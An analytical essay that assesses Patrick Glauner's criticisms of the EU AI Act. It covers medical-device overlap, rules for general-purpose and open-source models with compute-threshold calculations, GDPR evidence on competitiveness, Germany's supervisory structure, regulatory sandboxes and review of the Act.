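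On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices too, as part of a wider revision of the device rules, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The European Parliament's position of 26 March 2026, three days after Glauner's hearing, would have made the MDR the main route for AI in medical devices, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) explains. A first round of final negotiations failed on 28 April. The agreement of 6 May left medical devices under both the AI Act and the MDR, MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) reports. The trade association did obtain the postponement it had asked for.

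For the maker of the lung program, the Omnibus changes several details:

- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the MDR and other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can fall away.
- By 1 August 2027 it is due to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of duties. Glauner had asked German authorities for guidelines by sector, including healthcare.
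- Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies have to accept.
- The company may test the program in real-world conditions before selling it, subject to safeguards, without joining a regulatory sandbox.
- Notified bodies approved under the MDR can assess the AI requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

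The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". A function in a scanner that only makes the device more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger somebody. This does not reduce the duties for the lung program, which is itself the medical device. As part of the outside assessment, the notified body must now also examine the company's quality management for AI.

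How much duplication remains depends on what the Commission specifies in 2027 and on the revision of the device rules, which is still under negotiation. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects that revision to become the main forum for settling the overlap (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). If the EU adopts the Commission's proposal, Glauner will get, for medical AI, much of what he asked for in 2021.

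The EU did not follow all of Glauner's advice. He had wanted lawmakers to check for overlaps with criminal law before adding bans. The EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, although the preamble acknowledges that such conduct may already break criminal law. The bans also apply to providers who put a system on the market without reasonable safeguards, whom criminal law may not cover.

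The postponement also delays any test of his broader forecast that the high-risk duties will inhibit innovation. The duties do not apply to recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed purposes until 2 December 2027, so there can be no evidence from practice before then. Companies may already be dropping projects in anticipation, but it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the duties, the cost of computing power, a shortage of investors or uncertainty about the dates.

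### General-purpose models and open source

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, with more urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Glauner told the 2024 hearing that he was critical of the weight the final Act gives these rules. He argued that open-source projects have little money and rely heavily on volunteers, so they could not meet the very high requirements and the Act would prevent open source. He also said somebody should examine whether commercial competitors had influenced the legislation to bring this about, but he offered no evidence that they had.

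An earlier draft of the Act gave more cause for this worry. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted developers of all foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Andrulis objected in *Stellungnahme* that a smaller company could not foresee the cost, and that this made even using open-source models problematic. The final Act requires only developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such broad risks.

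Other developers have four duties. They must document the model for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training data. In *Ausnahmen für Open Source*, the lawyer Boecker (2024) sets out the Act's exceptions for free and open-source licences. Open-source developers do not have to document the model for the authorities or inform companies that build on it, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and let everybody use, change and share the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, and a developer who charges for the model loses the exemption.

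The exemption also ends where a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, which makes a big difference:

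| Model, trained on 15 trillion tokens | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, all in use | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion in use | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, all in use | $9 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |

Volunteers are unlikely to train a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. A modern AI chip performs perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so that much training would take about seven million chip-hours and cost €14 million at €2 an hour. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations, which would cost about €140,000 at the same price. Volunteers who adapt somebody else's model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original.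 Glauner's objection therefore applies to few of the people he had in mind. It applies better to a publicly funded laboratory or a small company that can pay for a large training run but not also for lawyers and safety testers.

Apertus, an open-source model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, is a real example of the table's first row. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre designed it with the Act's transparency duties in mind and released it in September 2025, a month after the duties began. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, three days after the duties began. The French company Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models.

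The Act has not prevented open releases, although Glauner said it would. But these developers had public money or investors, and nobody can count the smaller projects that may have given up. He told the committee in 2024 that exemptions alone would not be enough and suggested public money to help open-source projects pay for testing. That proposal still makes sense for projects near the threshold. In GDToday's August 2024 interview, *German AI expert explores boundaries between innovation and regulation*, he said the rules for generative AI might be so strict that large companies would comply easily while small ones struggled. The Act partly allows for this, since its heaviest duties depend on computing power that few small companies can afford.

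At the same hearing, Glauner predicted that OpenAI would sooner or later be unable to keep up with innovation from open source. That has not happened so far, and open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by some months. He set no deadline, so he could still turn out to be right. But the strongest open models now come from companies, many of them Chinese, so if one overtook OpenAI, the credit would belong mostly to a company rather than to volunteers.

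The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. The fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of most applications that a developer builds on its own model, so companies such as OpenAI will deal mainly with one authority. In 2024, Kilian Groß expected the office to have about 100 staff.

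The Commission began with a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. It is less clear how far the AI Office can act on incidents inside a company's laboratory, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

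## European competitiveness and how Germany should apply the Act

Glauner's economic objection to the AI Act is that it hurts small companies more than large ones. Every provider of a high-risk system has to pay for legal advice, documentation and new procedures, however few customers it has. Large American and Chinese companies can bear these costs, but many smaller European ones will give up, move away or never enter the market. Their customers will then go to the large companies, so the Act will strengthen the powerful technology companies it was meant to restrain. Glauner cites the GDPR as a precedent for this effect.

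### Fixed costs and the GDPR

Small companies pay more for compliance in proportion to their revenue because some of the costs are fixed. A fixed cost of €300,000 a year would be 15 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €2 million and 0.0003 per cent for one that earns €100 billion. Other costs grow with the business, since a provider with fifty high-risk systems needs fifty technical files.

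The Act could hurt European companies most, even though foreign companies have the same duties when they sell in the EU. A start-up from Texas can grow at home first and pay for compliance out of its American revenue, while one from Bavaria has to comply before its first sale in its home market.

Research on the GDPR offers a test of the later steps. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies with more and less business in the EU, before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Their 2022 working paper found that companies exposed to the regulation lost an average of 8 per cent of their profits and 2 per cent of their sales. Small technology companies lost almost twice the average share of profits, while the regulation had little effect on large ones.

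Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured concentration among the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR began to apply, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew.

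A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares $s_i$:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Four vendors with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market give a concentration index of 0.30. If websites drop the smallest vendor and do not replace it, the others' shares become 44, 33 and 22 per cent, and the index rises by 19 per cent, to 0.36, although none of the three has gained a customer. Christian Peukert and colleagues, who followed 110,000 websites, found that Google also gained market share after the GDPR while losing business, because its rivals lost more. The effect that Johnson and his co-authors measured had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors.

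Fewer new products appeared too. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the number of new apps fell by half, and they attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR. Nearly all the apps were available in Europe, so the team had to rely largely on comparing the store before and after the GDPR took effect, and other changes in the store may explain part of the drop.

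Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the GDPR's effect on venture investment by comparing EU start-ups with American ones. In the 2018 version of their study, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 per cent. Their data ended a few months after the GDPR began to apply. Investment in European start-ups reached a record in 2021, while the GDPR was in force, so the law did not cause a lasting collapse in investment.

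Glauner's account of the GDPR therefore holds up fairly well, at least for the first months and for online advertising. It is less clear how much of it applies to the AI Act. The GDPR covers almost every company that keeps customer data, while the Act's heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems. A small maker of diagnostic software often competes with other specialised companies, not with Google. But customers' caution could have the same effect under both laws. A hospital worried about compliance may choose a well-known supplier, just as websites worried about the GDPR may have kept Google and dropped a small vendor.

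### Capital, energy and a divided market

At a press briefing early in 2026, Glauner himself gave other reasons why European AI companies struggle. According to the Science Media Center transcript, he said energy costs are a problem for anyone who wants to build large language models in Germany. He said many German start-ups go to the United States, partly because of regulation and partly because venture capital is easier to get there. He complained that German insurers manage trillions but are not allowed to invest the money in venture capital.

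That last point is exaggerated, since EU insurance law allows such investments but makes them expensive. Under the standard formula, insurers have to hold capital worth roughly half the value of most unlisted shares, but none for the risk that a member state defaults on bonds issued in its own currency. The effect is much as Glauner describes, and he again wants lighter regulation, this time of insurers.

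He also warned against talking Germany down. His studies with partners ranked it about fifth in the world by number of AI companies and in some cases seventh for research, innovation and experts. These rankings suggest that European regulation had not crippled the industry, although most of the Act's duties did not yet apply.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave similar reasons in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The EU raises 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a billion-dollar valuation, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But Draghi also blamed regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws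 on technology, criticised the GDPR and the AI Act, and in September 2025 called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees more directly with Glauner. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes Europe's lag to four other causes: a divided digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws with a culture that punishes failure, and a weak policy for attracting foreign talent. The timing supports her, since Amazon, Google and Facebook all started at least a decade before the GDPR applied, and Europe produced no equivalent in those years.

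The two explanations are compatible. Old weaknesses can explain why Europe has no equivalent of Google, while new compliance costs make it harder for the next company to catch up. But if Bradford is right about the main causes, repealing the AI Act would not bring in much capital or unify the market. Differences between national company, tax and labour laws are also a regulatory burden, which common European rules can reduce. This weakens Glauner's earlier argument that 27 competing national AI laws would do no harm.

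When the moderator asked for an example of a company that the Act had held back, Glauner did not name one. He said that companies hear that something is forbidden or restricted, become afraid and drop AI altogether. He advises them to go ahead with AI because he considers the bans manageable. His evidence is what companies tell him, and he is also paid to advise companies. The Science Media Center's summary page for the briefing, *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, quotes him as seeing no conflict of interest.

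At the same briefing, Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, attributed this fear to a communications disaster. She shared Glauner's criticism of the Act's definition of AI and thought the Commission's guidelines had made the problem worse. But she said people had come to see the Act as a monster that makes AI development in Europe impossible, and that this is simply not true. If she is right, exaggerated warnings do some of the damage, including Glauner's 2022 forecast that almost every AI system would be high-risk. He made a similar complaint about others in 2024, when he told the Bundestag that some law firms spread fear on LinkedIn to win clients.

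### Training, professorships and a laboratory like CERN

Glauner would rather spend effort on building AI than on checking it. In his 2021 paper he proposed AI training at every level of education, joint projects between universities and companies, and a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN. At the 2024 hearing he called supervision a downstream measure and asked for measures that come earlier. According to the Bundestag transcript, he said everybody in a company, from skilled workers to managers, should understand AI.

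Glauner cites Bavaria's Hightech Agenda as a model. The programme, launched in 2019, includes a thousand new professorships, and he said much would be gained if every German state did the same. As a professor at a Bavarian university, he has an interest in such funding, but he also argued that the new degree courses would supply enough specialists in the medium term. He said these specialists should mostly work in industry and research, not in supervisory authorities.

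More graduates help a start-up only if it can afford to hire them, and some will move to the United States, where more capital is available. Joint projects address the problem more directly, because they can turn research into products and give a small company access to experts it could not employ.

The comparison with CERN works best for computing power. CERN's members share accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and training the largest AI models has become similarly expensive. The EU has taken up the idea in two ways. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. In November 2025 it launched RAISE, a network that gives scientists shared access to computing power, data and expertise. Neither is a single laboratory with its own permanent research staff, which is much of what makes CERN distinctive.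 American and Chinese companies could also use whatever such a laboratory published, a problem that particle physicists mostly don't have.

These proposals do not depend on Glauner's case against the Act. The EU could fund all of them and keep the law.

### One authority or many

The member states enforce most of the AI Act. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves outside testing bodies. States can generally choose how to organise this, as the European Commission confirmed to the Bundestag in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024).

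Glauner told the committee in 2024 that no single AI authority could handle everything, because AI is built into farm equipment, industrial machines and other products, and supervisors have to understand each field. He did not want data protection or consumer protection bodies in charge, because he doubted that Germany would remain competitive under them. He said that applying the GDPR had failed, since companies lacked legal certainty even between one German state and another. Robert Kilian of the KI Bundesverband similarly told the hearing that, according to founders, dealing with data protection authorities was much more intensive in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich.

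Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities, because the governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024. The ministry for digital affairs published a draft law in September 2025, and a revised government bill was before the Bundestag in March 2026. It divides market surveillance as follows:

| AI system | Authority under the March 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| Most systems, such as recruitment software | Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways |
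| Products that already have a supervisor | The existing authority for that product |
| Systems used in regulated financial services | BaFin, the financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for federal policing, border control and similar sensitive uses | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Systems of the states' own public bodies | Authorities chosen by each state |
| Journalism and advertising by media providers | State media authorities |

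In his statement for the March 2026 hearing, Glauner welcomes the use of existing authorities, which already have expertise in finance and IT security. He also supports the planned coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which can bring in outside experts. But he writes that the need for such a centre shows that fragmented supervision is inherently problematic. He argues that a start-up or global company deciding where in the EU to launch first will prefer a country with a one-stop shop. In Germany, it would first have to work out who is responsible and might have to negotiate with several regulators at once.

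The two positions are compatible if the one-stop shop is only a point of contact. A company would write to the Bundesnetzagentur, which Glauner recommends as the central contact, and the agency would consult the specialised authorities. This would save the company from searching for the right office. But if two authorities disagreed, somebody would need the power to decide between them, and Glauner does not say who. The specialised authorities could not make their own decisions if a single authority always had the last word.

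For example, suppose a company sells exam-grading software, a high-risk use, to state schools in Bavaria and Thuringia. Each state's authority supervises how its schools use the software. If Bavaria accepts the company's instructions for human oversight but Thuringia requires a second teacher to check every grade, the company may have to redesign its product for Thuringia. The Bundesnetzagentur can issue guidance, but the states do not have to follow it.

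Kilian (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, proposes that a lead authority, usually the Bundesnetzagentur, work out a common interpretation, and that any state departing from it be required to give its reasons publicly. He supports the Bundesnetzagentur's central role and wants BaFin to remain responsible for finance.

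Lajla Fetic, now at the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe, expects more than a hundred German authorities to have AI duties, while Spain and Poland have named one authority each. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), she calls for a formal procedure for authorities to reach agreement with each other. She would have preferred fewer authorities, but thinks this might require a treaty between the federal government and the states.

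The legal scholar Botta (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, also finds that the draft implementing law lacks a binding way to settle conflicts. He suggests borrowing from the GDPR, under which a European board can settle disputes between national authorities. Glauner cites the GDPR as a failure, but this mechanism is a remedy for the problem he describes.

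German constitutional law limits what a one-stop shop can do. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, told the 2024 hearing that the federal government could supervise AI alone or leave it to the states. It could not set up a central office to supervise AI jointly with state authorities, because the constitution does not allow such mixed administration. Kilian's duty to explain may avoid this problem, since each state would still make its own decisions.

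Glauner's rejection of data protection bodies also conflicts with EU law in one area. For AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, Article 74(8) of the Act requires supervision by data protection authorities or by a body that meets the same independence conditions. The bill gives the federal part of this supervision to the new chamber. Botta considers the chamber unlawful in its planned form, because the president of the Bundesnetzagentur chairs it, it has no budget of its own and its members need no expertise in data protection. He would give the task to the data protection authorities. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), raised the same doubt about the earlier draft at the press briefing. If the EU's Court of Justice agreed with them, companies that sell to the police would lose the legal certainty that Glauner wants for them.

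Glauner's statement does not mention the chamber. For security uses, he wants more advice from ZITiS, the federal agency that supplies the security authorities with technology. The government plans a unit there to assess algorithms, but he points out that the budget provides no separate money for it. ZITiS has the technical knowledge, but it also develops tools for the police, so its advice could not replace independent supervision.

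The bill gives the Bundesnetzagentur 43 posts, about 33 of them for specialist work. Glauner approves of placing most of them in the higher civil service, where the pay can attract experts. Kilian thinks 43 may be too few, because Spain's AI authority has about 55 staff for a smaller industry and slightly narrower duties. He cites surveys in which 20 to 40 per cent of companies' AI systems could be high-risk, well above the 5 to 15 per cent that other experts passed on to the committee. But one of these surveys comes from his own association and dates from 2022, before the Act's text was final.

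Glauner's most practical request is for checklists, guidelines for each industry, worked examples and named contacts. At the briefing he said he had helped write a legal commentary that spends twenty or thirty pages on the Act's definition of AI, and that this does not help anybody apply it. A company needs a few pages that leave it perhaps 95 per cent certain. Fetic also asks for templates and checklists for small companies. These would lower the fixed cost at the start of Glauner's causal chain without any change to the Act.

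### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company can test an AI system with an authority's guidance. The Act requires every member state to have access to at least one. In 2021 Glauner feared that companies would have to expose their intellectual property to the authority. Article 78 of the final Act reduces this risk by requiring authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, but a company cannot undo a leak.

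Glauner later questioned the benefit of sandboxes. He told the committee in 2024 that they do not lower the Act's requirements and that the authority can only refrain from imposing penalties. He still wanted Germany to start early, as Spain had done in 2022. By March 2026 he was more sceptical. Without naming any country or company, he wrote that experience abroad often showed little effect, that many start-ups would face much work for a small benefit, and that some innovative companies were moving development to less regulated regions.

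Glauner is right that the requirements stay the same, but sandboxes offer more than an exemption from fines. A participating company receives written proof of what it has tested, which authorities and notified bodies must take into account when they assess the product. Under Article 59, it may also reuse personal data collected for other purposes to develop certain systems in the public interest, such as those that detect diseases. For a medical start-up that lacks training data, this could matter more than the exemption from fines.

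At the 2024 hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association called sandboxes a great opportunity. She wanted a fast lane that admits whole companies, so that a start-up would not have to reapply when it changes its product. She also wanted advisers to work separately from inspectors, arguing that nobody speaks openly to an official who is looking for mistakes. She said this works well in Britain. Kilian makes the same two demands and would judge the sandbox team by how many companies complete the programme rather than how many violations it finds.

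Evidence from British finance supports her. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements studied the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox and found that companies that entered it raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than comparable companies outside it. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The authority chose the participants, so part of the difference may arise because it picked better companies. Investors may also value a regulator's attention more in finance than in other sectors, because a financial company often cannot trade without a licence. Still, the result contradicts the idea that sandboxes generally achieve little.

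Fetic adds that authorities learn from the tests and can use the results in later cases, a benefit Glauner overlooks. She would therefore admit systems whose legal position is unclear and pay for real test facilities as well as legal advice. A sandbox run this way could produce the worked examples that Glauner wants for everybody else. Because only one is planned at the Bundesnetzagentur, few companies would take part directly, and most of the benefit would come from the published lessons.

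### Monitoring and repeal

Glauner told the committee in 2024 that governments should constantly monitor the AI Act, amend it where necessary and repeal it if need be. He argued that a law on a fast-moving technology is out of date as soon as lawmakers adopt it.

The Act provides for some of this. The Commission has to review the bans and the high-risk list every year and can change the high-risk list, within limits, without a new law. Article 112 also requires the Commission to review supervision every four years, though Glauner cited it as placing this duty on the member states. The Commission first has to report on supervision by August 2028 and on the Act as a whole by August 2029. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, the first of these reports will come too early to contain much evidence of their cost. Glauner did not say what result would justify repeal, such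 as a certain fall in the number of new AI companies or in investment.

The Bundestag could not repeal the Act. The Commission would have to propose a repeal, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to agree. National governments could then pass their own AI laws. Büttner-Thiel had warned the committee against such a patchwork of national laws because most founders aim at the whole European market from the start.
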